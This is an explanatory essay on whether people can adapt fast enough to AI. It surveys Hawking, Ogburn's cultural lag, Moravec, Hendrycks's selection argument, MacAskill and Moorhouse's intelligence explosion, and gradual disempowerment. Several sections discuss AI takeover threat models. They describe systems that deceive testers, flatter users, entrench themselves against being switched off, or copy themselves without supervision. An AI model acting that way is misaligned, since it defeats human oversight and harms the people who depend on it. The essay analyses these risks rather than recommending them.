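# Can People Adapt Fast Enough to Avoid Being Made Obsolete by Machines?

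## The argument that people adapt too slowly

People have worried for at least a century that technology changes faster than they can adjust to it. The physicist Stephen Hawking applied this worry to artificial intelligence (AI) in a BBC interview that aired on 2 December 2014. He called primitive forms of AI very useful, including the one in his speech system that learned his habits and suggested the next word, but he feared a machine that could match or surpass people. According to BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that it would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, while humans, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded". According to the fuller quotation in Rappler, he predicted this would happen once people had developed "full artificial intelligence".

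The remark compares two speeds, and Hawking gave rough figures for both in the Financial Times article *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*. Genetic engineering might improve people, but the benefit would take about 18 years to appear. Computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months, according to the rule of thumb known as Moore's law. At that rate, computer speed and memory would double twelve times, growing about 4,000-fold, before the first benefit to people appeared.

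The comparison leaves out most of what people do when their circumstances change. The Financial Times also reported that Hawking's new equipment let him speak and write twice as fast, an improvement that required no genetic change. Whether people adapt too slowly therefore depends largely on what counts as adapting.

### Three ways for people to adapt, and one for machines

*Genetic adaptation* is a change in how common certain gene variants are in a population, caused by natural selection over generations. Many adults can digest milk because their ancestors kept cattle, and those who could live on milk left more children. *Cultural adaptation* is a change in what people know, believe and do, which spreads through learning. For example, a grandmother can learn to make video calls from a grandchild in an afternoon. *Institutional adaptation* is a change in laws, organisations, markets and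 norms in response to new conditions. Governments introduced driving licences and traffic lights, for instance, after cars had filled the streets. Hawking's sentence mentions only genetic adaptation, which is by far the slowest of the three.

A machine learning system learns from examples and practice, while older software followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. Training gradually adjusts a very large number of internal values so that the system's outputs score better. Developers then train a successor with more computing power, more data or better methods, and they can copy the result to every user at once. People can't copy skills to one another this way, so each child has to learn to read from the beginning, even if the parents read well.

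*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from the AI-testing organisation METR, attributes recent gains in AI to stronger logical reasoning, better use of software tools and greater reliability in carrying a task through. METR summarises progress as a *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The 2025 paper found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a system with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, because most of the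 test tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and AI abilities are uneven.

The *speed gap* is the difference between how fast machine abilities improve and how fast people adapt by any of the three routes. Machines certainly improve faster than human genes change, but that does little to settle whether people can keep up, because people have adapted to nearly every past change in technology through new habits and new rules.

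### Ogburn's cultural lag

In his 1922 book *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature*, the American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn asked whether habits and rules change quickly enough. According to *William Fielding Ogburn*, by the Society for the History of Technology, the book grew out of a list of "great questions" he had drawn up when he was young. One was how an animal with the nature of a cave man adapts to life in a modern city.

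Ogburn accepted that human biology had probably not changed in any important way since the last ice age, but denied that this alone made people unfit for cities. He argued that two thousand years may be long enough for people to adapt civilisation to themselves, even though it is too short for evolution to adapt them to civilisation. His argument directly answers Hawking's sentence, which came ninety-two years later.

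Ogburn thought the trouble lay within culture. Machines, buildings and goods ("material culture") change first, and the customs, laws and organisations people use to live with them ("adaptive culture") change later. *Cultural lag* is the delay between the two, when old rules govern new conditions they do not fit.

Ogburn tested the idea on American industrial accidents. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue and prove the employer negligent. This worked tolerably when tools were simple and accidents few, but badly in factories and on railways, especially because employers could escape payment by showing that the worker had accepted the risk when taking the job, had been careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. In one New York investigation of 902 accidents, 44 per cent of the injured received nothing, not even medical expenses. The remedy was workmen's compensation,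 which pays according to the type of injury and does away with the lawsuit.

Ogburn measured the lag from when workers' compensation laws were needed to when they were adopted. Five states had such laws in force at the beginning of 1912 and 42 of the 48 did by the end of 1921, so he dated their adoption to about 1915. He had no early accident statistics, so he estimated when the need arose. About 3.5 million men worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870. At the death rate of the 1910s, roughly one per thousand a year, some 3,500 of them would have died at work that year. Ogburn judged that compensation was needed by some point between 1850 and 1870, which gives a lag of about half a century. If the same death rate held throughout, about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910.

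Two features of the case bear on machines today. Most of the delay came before the first law, and once a few states had acted, nearly all the others followed within a decade. The delay also differed between countries with much the same machinery, since Germany and Austria passed compensation acts in the 1880s. The fifty-year lag was therefore due to American courts and legislatures rather than a fixed limit on how fast institutions can change. Ogburn allowed that rules could even come before the technology, but only with a very high degree of planning, prediction and control, which he was pessimistic about achieving. He thought that if inventions kept accelerating, the lags would accumulate, perhaps until people removed many of them at once in a revolution.

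The argument's weak point is that someone has to judge when an adjustment is due. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the history of the idea of cultural lag, reports that it stayed popular from the 1920s through the 1950s although critics attacked it as subjective. Somebody who believed that workers should bear the risks of the jobs they take, for example, would see no lag in the same accident figures. Briggle and Mitcham conclude in *Cultural Lag* that catching up is more than a technical matter, because it requires decisions about what a good life and a good society are. Likewise, anyone who says that the law is behind AI is assuming a view of what the law ought to be by now. Such claims are not all arbitrary, though, since few people today would defend leaving 44 per cent of the injured with nothing.

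Ogburn's idea has lasted in a shorter form. Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson* quotes Wilson, a biologist, as saying in a 2009 discussion that humanity has "paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology", a combination he called terrifically dangerous. Hawking compared machines only with genes, but Wilson also included institutions, which in his description change more slowly than technology and faster than instinct.

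### The argument in three premises

Hawking gave the argument in a sentence. Written out, it needs at least these premises:

1. Machine abilities grow faster than human ones.
2. Roles pass to whoever performs them better.
3. People who lose their roles lose their influence or their existence.

Here, a *role* is any position that gives a person income, standing or influence, such as a job, a command or a seat on a board. *Displacement* means that a machine takes over a role that a person held. *Obsolescence* means that nobody needs people for these roles any longer. A critic can reject any one of the three premises and still accept the other two.

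The most direct way to deny that machine abilities will outgrow human ones is to say that they will stop short. *We won't ever be silicon slaves, insists an AI expert*, a reply to Hawking, rests on the claim that computers will never replicate all human cognitive faculties. If that is right, machines can improve very fast and still level off below people in something that matters. The claim is now persuasive only if it is about particular faculties, and the best current candidate is judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's latest round of tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and reward works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and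 mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to show.

A milder denial concerns how fast machines are improving. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the projected task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. This is a serious objection to forecasts that put superhuman machines a year or two away. It is a weaker objection to Hawking's premise, which only needs machines to improve faster than people, and Naam's own figures show them still improving.

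Hawking thought the growth would come from AI improving itself. In 2015 he placed the threshold at the point where an AI becomes better than people at designing AI, in answers to the public that Tegmark (2015) reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. AI has already begun to speed up its own development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human researchers at some point in 2027. Until then, AI still needs people to help redesign it.

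The phrase "human ones" in the first premise is also ambiguous. It could mean the abilities of an unaided brain, which hardly grow at all. Or it could mean what people can do with their tools, training and organisations, in which case some of the machines' progress counts as human progress too, and the premise becomes much harder to assess.

A machine that outperforms a person takes over that person's role only if people decide to give it the role. A reply to Hawking in The Conversation illustrates this with ordinary cases, from pocket calculators to air traffic control, in which people delegate to machines to save time, cut costs or gain accuracy. People can in principle decide otherwise, and a law can reserve a role for a person however well a machine scores on tests.

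But the same list of motives includes cost, so a machine may take over a role while doing it *worse* than the person who held it, if it is cheap enough. The Conversation gives examples of delegation that went badly, including power grid closures after computer errors and, on some accounts, the stock market crash of 1987. "Better" in the second premise therefore has to mean better to whoever assigns the role, and that person may care about little besides the price. On this reading, people could lose roles well before machines surpass them.

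Stephen Hawking gave a clear reason to doubt that losing one's role means losing everything else. Asked in 2015 about mass unemployment, he said the outcome would depend on how wealth was distributed. Everyone could live in luxurious leisure if the owners of the machines shared the wealth, but most people could end up miserably poor if the owners successfully lobbied against sharing it. The machines and job losses are the same in both outcomes, so the difference is political. Hawking thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome.

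People with a life of leisure might be rich and still have no say in decisions. The third premise, like Hawking's word "superseded", covers several losses of very different severity without distinguishing them. The Associated Press, in *Hawking* (2014), took the interview as a warning that the human race could become extinct, and Hawking had said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". But a new champion or government can supersede the old one without killing anybody. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC for the same report that people cannot know whether a machine cleverer than themselves would help them, sideline them or destroy them. Sidelined people have suffered a *loss of status*, a fall in their standing or influence relative to machines, which need not make them poorer or fewer, whereas *extinction* means that no human beings are left.

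The argument's premises support a loss of status far better than they support extinction. For machines to end humanity, something must go wrong besides people adapting slowly. In his 2015 answers, Hawking described a very capable AI whose goals conflict with human ones and which gathers resources because they help with almost any goal. He compared humanity to an anthill in a valley that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric project. The ants are in danger because they are in the way of something much more powerful, and they would be in the same danger if they adapted twice as fast. Obsolescence might make people easier to push aside, but the case for extinction depends mainly on claims about what goals machines will have and what they will be able to do.

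### Four answers

Writers who take the speed gap seriously disagree about where it leads. Some conclude that machines will replace people because competition favours whatever performs best. Hawking later came close to this view. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence 'may replace humans altogether'* reports that he told Wired someone would design an AI that improves and replicates itself, "a new form of life that outperforms humans". Others follow Ogburn and expect institutions to fall behind, so that people lose income or control under rules made for an earlier technology, even if no machine competes with them for survival. A third group rejects both conclusions and holds that laws, firms, schools and the machines themselves, used as tools, adjust quickly enough for people to keep their place. Still others think the speeds can be changed, either by enhancing people,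 as Hawking hoped genetic engineering would do, or by slowing the machines down.

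## The view that competition will select machines over people

The idea that machines will replace people by outcompeting them is almost as old as the theory of evolution. In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. Butler argued that people were building their own successors as rulers of the earth.

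Butler began by arguing that machines had changed faster than animals and plants. In his account, all machinery descended from the lever and had already advanced to the giant steamship *Great Eastern*. He held that "subservience to the use of man" shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals and plants. People kept the designs that served them and dropped the rest, so watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. Because people kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, he expected machines eventually to have something that did for them what intellect had done for people.

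Butler expected people to survive, but to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought they would probably live better for it, since the machines would need them for feeding, repairs and above all reproduction. Steam engines do not breed, but he thought they might eventually, because people would want them to. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people's servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this; one footnote, for example, discusses the vestigial organs of the tobacco pipe. In a later piece, "Lucubratio Ebria" (reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, 1914), he argued nearly the opposite, that machines are extra limbs of the human body. But the letter already contains the central idea of the modern argument, that machines could come to rule without anyone wanting them to if people simply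 keep preferring the more useful machine.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea a timetable. His book *Mind Children* (1988) describes a future in which a "tide of cultural change" has carried humanity off and its artificial offspring have taken its place. The political scientist Charles Rubin opened a critical essay in The New Atlantis, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (2003), with that passage. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate that a whole brain performs ten trillion operations a second. Since machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, he expected robots to reach general human competence between 2030 and 2040 and then design their own successors.

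Like Hawking after him, Moravec thought human biology changes too slowly to keep pace. In a caption in *Robot* (1998), he contrasts a village with Manhattan and writes that culture changed "much too fast for our biology to have kept up". He thought machines would continue that cultural change without needing human bodies.

### The South American mammals

*Robot* also compares people to South America's marsupials, in a passage that the computer scientist Bill Joy brought to a wide audience by quoting it in WIRED's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). South America was once cut off from North America and, in Moravec's telling, full of marsupials, the mammals whose young typically grow in a pouch. When the Isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals, whose young develop for longer in the womb, came down from the north. They had slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and ways of reproducing,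 and they eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, because competing robot industries would bid up the prices of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

Moravec's palaeontology is wrong in most of its details. Marsupials shared the continent with sloths, anteaters, armadillos and native hoofed mammals, according to The Conversation's *South America is filled with mammals of North American origin*. Sloths and armadillos are placentals, so this was not a contest between marsupials and placentals. The exchange of animals between the continents was also far slower than Moravec supposed. The land bridge formed around 3 million years ago, and Courthouse News reports that the exchange began roughly 10 million years ago and peaked during the Ice Age, which ended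 11,700 years ago. Marsupials also survived. More than 90 species still live in South America, over a quarter of all living marsupial species, according to *South American Fossil Mammals*. Opossums and armadillos spread the other way, into North America.

Northern lineages did come out of the exchange much better. Courthouse News reports that this was partly because so many southern species died out during the period that fewer remained to go north. Northern competitors and predators may have caused some of those extinctions, but the climate was also changing, so the outcome doesn't necessarily show that the northern species were fitter. Weaker competitors often survive anyway. A flask of seawater holds many species of plankton living on the same nutrients. Quanta Magazine (2018) reports that ecologists often explain this puzzle by pointing to predators that multiply along with whichever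 species is winning.

So the case supports a weaker claim than Moravec's, that newcomers can displace much of an established fauna over a very long time, with many survivors. It is also a poor guide to machines because people build them and can choose which to allow and tax them, while the southern mammals had no such control over the northern ones. Moravec took this control into account. He specified a completely free market because he thought governments could otherwise tax robot industries to keep people comfortable, perhaps for a long time.

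### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection rather than from particular animals. Individuals must differ (*variation*), later ones must resemble earlier ones (*retention*), and some variants must spread more than others (*differential fitness*). Fitness here means only how widely something spreads, not how good it is.

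Selection does not require genes, and Hendrycks gives the web browser as an example. Microsoft used its monopoly to push Internet Explorer, but users left it for faster and safer browsers, and Microsoft's replacement runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. AI systems also seem to meet the conditions for selection. Firms and armies adapt them to different purposes, developers build each version from the code, data and designs of earlier ones, and customers adopt some far more than others.

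Hendrycks rests the generality of this on the Price equation, a piece of mathematics that describes how any trait changes in a population. When copies are faithful, it reduces to:

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ average *w*

Here *z* is how much of the trait each variant has, *w* is how many copies it leaves, and Cov, the covariance, measures how much the two vary together. Suppose that half of all AI purchasing agents ask a manager before spending money and half do not. Firms find the independent agents more convenient and, without intending to reduce oversight, make three copies of each independent agent and one copy of each agent that asks. The average number of copies is 2 and the covariance is 0.5, so the independent share rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from a half to three quarters, in one generation.

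How much a population evolves depends more on the number of generations than on the number of years. A human generation takes nine months of pregnancy and around twenty years of upbringing, but Hendrycks thinks AI systems that modify their own code could eventually go through several generations in minutes. If so, they would evolve much faster than people.

Firms and states do the selecting. Hendrycks imagines a company that first gives an AI detailed instructions for its advertising and has employees check the results. After a year without mistakes, the company drops the checks to save money and just asks for a new campaign. Later it lets the AI control its bank accounts and hire and fire staff. Competitors have to follow or lose business. States face a harsher version of the same choice. Hendrycks describes leaders who might reasonably accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous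 weapons, because they see certain defeat if they hold back and the enemy does not.

The most disputed step is from selection to *selfishness*, by which Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without any intention. He gives several reasons to expect it. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has all the options of a law-abiding agent, plus illegal ones. A system that has become part of daily operations is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. Deception can spread because developers can only remove the faults they notice. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests with software that changed how the engine ran during the test, and an AI that behaved well only when tested would pass in the same way.

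Hendrycks doubts that the usual causes of cooperation among animals would lead AI systems to cooperate with people. Returning favours benefits one side only while the other has something to offer, and relatedness would lead AI systems to favour one another. He does not think the outcome is certain. In his view, selection is bound to occur, but its strength will depend on how fast the systems adapt, how much they vary and how fiercely their owners compete.

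His definition of selfishness is very broad, though. It covers an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. Selfishness in this sense has surely spread already, but the frightening part of the conclusion depends on AI systems wanting to survive or rule, which does not follow.

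### Can machines become the better competitors?

Hendrycks expects machines to surpass people at practically everything. The AI expert Mark Bishop denies that machines can do this, and he replied to Hawking that people will never be "silicon slaves". In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, he argues that computers lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight.

Bishop's argument about understanding relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. In this thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions about Chinese stories by following a rulebook. The answers are right, but the person understands nothing, and Searle holds that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. Bishop's own argument about consciousness is that almost any object's changing states can be matched to the steps of a program, so if running a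 program were enough to make a robot conscious, there would be minds everywhere, even in a cup of tea. He concludes that anyone who finds this absurd should reject the idea of conscious machines.

Even if both arguments succeed, they give little reason to think machines would lose a competition with people. Searle assumes in his example that the answers are good, and customers pay for good answers. Consciousness may matter a great deal to whether machines would be worthy successors, but a firm choosing between suppliers does not test for it.

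The claim about mathematics is easier to check. Bishop takes it from the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that mathematicians establish many of their results in a way that no computation can reproduce. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AI systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils, by solving four of the six problems. By late 2026 AI systems were also proving theorems that no mathematician had proved before. Penrose may still be right about how human mathematicians think, but his argument is no longer a reason to expect that machines will remain unable to produce important proofs.

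Current systems have weaknesses, such as the poor judgment METR found when it asked them to design new evaluations. These are practical shortcomings, and Bishop's arguments give no particular reason to think they are permanent. He also accepts that AI could threaten humanity's existence without ever becoming more intelligent than people. He worries that badly designed autonomous weapons, set against each other, could escalate a conflict to catastrophe.

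### Wild animals and domestic ones

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that this proves much less than Hendrycks thinks. Dog breeding also meets these conditions, and Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. The Price equation applies equally well to wolves and spaniels because it doesn't specify who decides which animals reproduce.

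They argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI meets a minimal definition, which also covers selectively bred animals such as spaniels, but then predicts the traits that come from blind selection, in which no one is choosing. They prefer to call AI domesticated, meaning that people control its reproduction. AI development also differs from wild evolution because engineers make large changes on purpose and companies borrow from their rivals, whereas animals mostly change in small steps and inherit from their parents. Domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal machines, but how it turns out depends on what its breeders want.

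In an appendix, Hendrycks considers whether AI development is artificial selection, like breeding, rather than natural selection. He sees little point in separating the two, because most of what people deliberately select in AI is whatever keeps them competitive. A company that selects for gentleness even when it reduces performance, he argues, will lose customers to one that doesn't.

Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and the security failures that allowed the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie helped bankrupt the company. Hendrycks also cites aviation, noting that deaths in American commercial flying fell by 95 per cent in twenty years, but he uses the example to argue for regulation. The two sides are closer than they appear, because Boudry and Friederich count regulation and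 liability among the pressures that determine which products survive.

They differ more over hidden faults. A plane crash is public and the airline pays for it, while an AI that has learned to pass its tests may look like the best product on the market. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that the selfishness would have to build up over many generations without designers responding to it.

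This is a good reply to the idea that selection will produce a scheming system without anyone noticing. It is a weaker reply to the idea that selection will produce smaller faults. Hendrycks observes that trainers who reward the answers they believe to be true also reward false answers that match their own mistakes. That could make a system flatter its users even if it had no prior motive to deceive them. Market competition may well spread such faults, which are hard to notice and pleasant for customers, but a drive to dominate people would need a further explanation.

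Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that AI systems would be a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money. Such systems would be like domestic animals that go feral when they regain control of their own breeding. Butler's steam engines could not copy themselves. Today's AI systems are closer to doing so, since they already do part of the work of building their successors, but people still decide which models to train and release.

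If AI systems took over those decisions, Boudry and Friederich think they would plan their own development, so selection still would not be blind. Moravec considered this in 1993 and concluded that Darwinian selection would "remain the final arbiter". He argued that even a superintelligence could predict little about a future full of other superintelligences, so some would make fatal mistakes and the rest would inherit what was left. Unlike Hendrycks, he expected the survivors to be fairly decent, because entities with long memories would trade with those that kept their word. This is only limited reassurance for people, who might have nothing left to trade.

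### From selection among machines to selection against people

Watches displaced clocks without harming the people who wore them. Competition among machines harms people only if the machines take something people depend on and people can no longer prevent it. Moravec describes how this might happen through a bidding war for matter, energy and space. But unlike the horses and dogs in Butler's letter, people have power to prevent it. They compete with machines for work, but they are also the owners, customers and voters who decide which machines get built and who receives the proceeds.

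In Moravec's 1993 essay, whether superior machines support people or devour them depends on whether human law applies. Where it does, robots outperform people at every job, yet people live in comfort. They keep the vote and deny it to robots, tax the robot companies, and lower the retirement age towards birth until nearly everyone draws a pension. The companies have the law built into their software and enjoy obeying it. Moravec thought this arrangement had weak points, because communities that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away, and companies competing for customers would learn to steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". In space, where they could not be taxed, machines that fell behind their neighbours would be eaten, and so might any people who joined them too late.

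Hendrycks's argument is strongest on how people might lose that protection. If companies that let AI choose their suppliers, staff and next AI grow faster than companies that insist on human approval, people will lose their role as selectors as well as their jobs. No individual machine has to be selfish for this to happen. People would be displaced and perhaps lose much of their influence, but extinction would require something more, such as machines taking the land and energy people live on. Hendrycks concludes that people would become "a displaced, second-class species", although he thinks worse is possible.

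Moravec welcomed the prospect of successors, partly because he thought people could join them. He believed that a person is a pattern that could survive a move from a brain to a machine. Rubin objects that a being with a different body, memory, sense of time and set of desires would have little in common with the person it replaced. Moravec partly conceded this in *Mind Children*, writing that people made immortal in this way would have to "die bit by bit" as they replaced parts of themselves to keep up with competitors. If Rubin is right, people can't escape the competition by becoming machines, because they wouldn't survive the change.

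Rubin also rejects the idea that evolution gives people any reason to step aside. He argues that a species has no duty to make way for a fitter one, and he finds it odd to expect kindness from the winners, since a beaten competitor is more likely to be called "prey" than "parent". Hendrycks, who finds Moravec's enthusiasm alarming, would agree with these objections to it. But they are much weaker against the prediction that competition will select machines over people. Rubin thinks the argument that "they" will build the machines if "we" do not is obviously thin, but he also lists powerful commercial, military and medical incentives to build them, and sees little promise in trying to limit what computers can do. Hendrycks's remedy is for companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to end the competition, since one that held back alone would leave the others under the same pressure.

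## The view that institutions will fall behind

Even if no machine outcompetes them, people can lose control of events that speed up while they still need as long as before to notice a problem, argue about it and pass a law. This mismatch, usually called the *pacing problem*, is essentially Ogburn's cultural lag applied to law and government. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), an article about robots and other AI with a physical body, argues that the lag is a deeper risk than job losses, because a government that falls behind cannot limit job losses, accidents or the concentration of profits before they become entrenched.

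Existing AI rules are already falling behind. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Some current rules, for example, treat a model more strictly if the computing power used to train it exceeds a threshold. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by giving them more computing power while they work on an answer, so a model can improve a great deal without crossing that threshold.

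### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider how large the mismatch could become if AI took over much of the world's research. They measure AI's contribution by how many human researchers it would take to do the same work. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. On the trends they describe, the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of the systems about 10-fold, so AI research effort grows about 25-fold. This makes little difference to the total while AI does only a small share of the world's research. But if AI ever did as much as all human researchers together, total research effort would be about 13 times as large a year later. They think this would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

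They squeeze the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade to convey what that would be like. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the thirteen-day standoff that brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in 1962, lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum, and the naval officer Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

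The danger comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call *asymmetric acceleration*, in which technology speeds up but human thinking, learning and conversation mostly do not. If everything sped up equally, the speed would not matter. If President Kennedy had also read, thought and talked ten times as fast, his 20 minutes would have been as good as three hours and twenty minutes, and history would have taken the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an equivalent world in which technology advances at its historical pace, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day. Officials in that world are as intelligent as real ones, but they have a tenth of the time to read reports and consult people.

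Some institutional delays come from required timetables rather than from how fast people think. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may be why its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to speed up unevenly, with rapid progress in mathematics and computer science while drug development still has to wait for slow experiments. Medicine regulators might therefore have more time to adjust than people responsible for computer security.

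Whether such a decade is coming depends partly on how strongly AI speeds up its own development. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated when AI progress would become self-sustaining, so that it kept accelerating even without more researchers or chips. In their model, this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for comparing AI models, to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Over the same period, engineers at Anthropic went from little clear benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9 per cent a point, below the 15 per cent required, and the engineers were probably overestimating.

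So the feedback was still too weak in September 2026, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger. This does not rule out a century in a decade, because MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the supply of chips will keep growing, and the 15 per cent threshold applies if it does not. But it does make the compressed century a conditional forecast. The pacing problem depends less on that forecast, since legislatures already have trouble with the present rate of change.

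### What people cannot leave to later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that better AI could solve some of the problems that AI creates. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, for instance, it makes little sense to spend heavily on searching by hand today. But they think other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and would then own the more capable AI that came later. Cunningham and colleagues similarly worry that rapid change could briefly give political elites extra power, which they could use to capture institutions permanently.

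Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China are racing to build *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any person. A country with a 20 per cent chance of winning everything should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent share, since it could get most of what it wants without owning the whole world. Both sides could therefore gain from promising in advance to share the benefits and respect each other's sovereignty. After the race, the winner would have no reason to agree. But the winner might have no reason to keep an earlier promise either, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard.

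The case that institutions will fall behind is stronger for processes that take years. Countries negotiate treaties slowly, politicians serve fixed terms, and officials who will make decisions about AI need time to learn the subject. Early choices can also stay in place for a long time. The last significant international agreement on outer space has been effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

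Good advice from AI can help governments only if they use it. In 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful AI models available to the public. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that governments can already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, yet officials often choose advisers for their loyalty, politics or personal connections. More capable AI advisers would not necessarily change that.

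### How people could stop being needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if AI improved steadily, with no sudden explosion in its abilities. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or refusing to buy from a company. But they attribute much of it to the fact that none of these systems can run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

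In the economy, people's work and their spending have supported each other. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas are paid to supply it, and the customer's money comes mainly from paid work too. If AI does the work instead, workers no longer earn that money, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want. Some of the damage could come early, since students and employers have less reason to invest in a skill they expect machines to take over.

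Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this need gave states a reason to educate their populations and extend political rights. They compare a state that lives off AI profits to a *rentier state*, which gets its income from something like oil and can therefore ignore its citizens. Governments also depend on people to enforce their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and even a dictator has to keep the army reasonably content. An automated force would remove this limit on a government's power.

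The comparison with oil states supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to, because a government can go on serving people it does not need if they have secure political rights. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. Democracies also pay pensions to millions of people whose labour they no longer need. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on younger workers, and Norway still taxes its citizens, so neither case shows what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

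People usually count on one system to correct another, as when voters demand regulation of companies that stop serving the public. Kulveit and colleagues argue that power in one system can just as easily be used to harm another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both governments and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system may also put more strain on another. If a government taxed AI companies and gave every citizen an income, it would replace lost wages. But citizens who used to fund the government would then depend on it for money, so they would have more need to influence it just when it had less reason to listen to them.

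Hendrycks's argument depended partly on AI systems becoming selfish, but in this view every system could do exactly what its owner asked. A company's AI would raise the company's profits and a ministry's AI would make the ministry more efficient, but together they could leave most people with little say. The process might start well before machines can work alone. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, expect people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If the humans in the winning teams have let the AI distort their judgments and values, important work could drift away from what people want even while a person still signs off on it.

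### Less time to develop cultural "antibodies"

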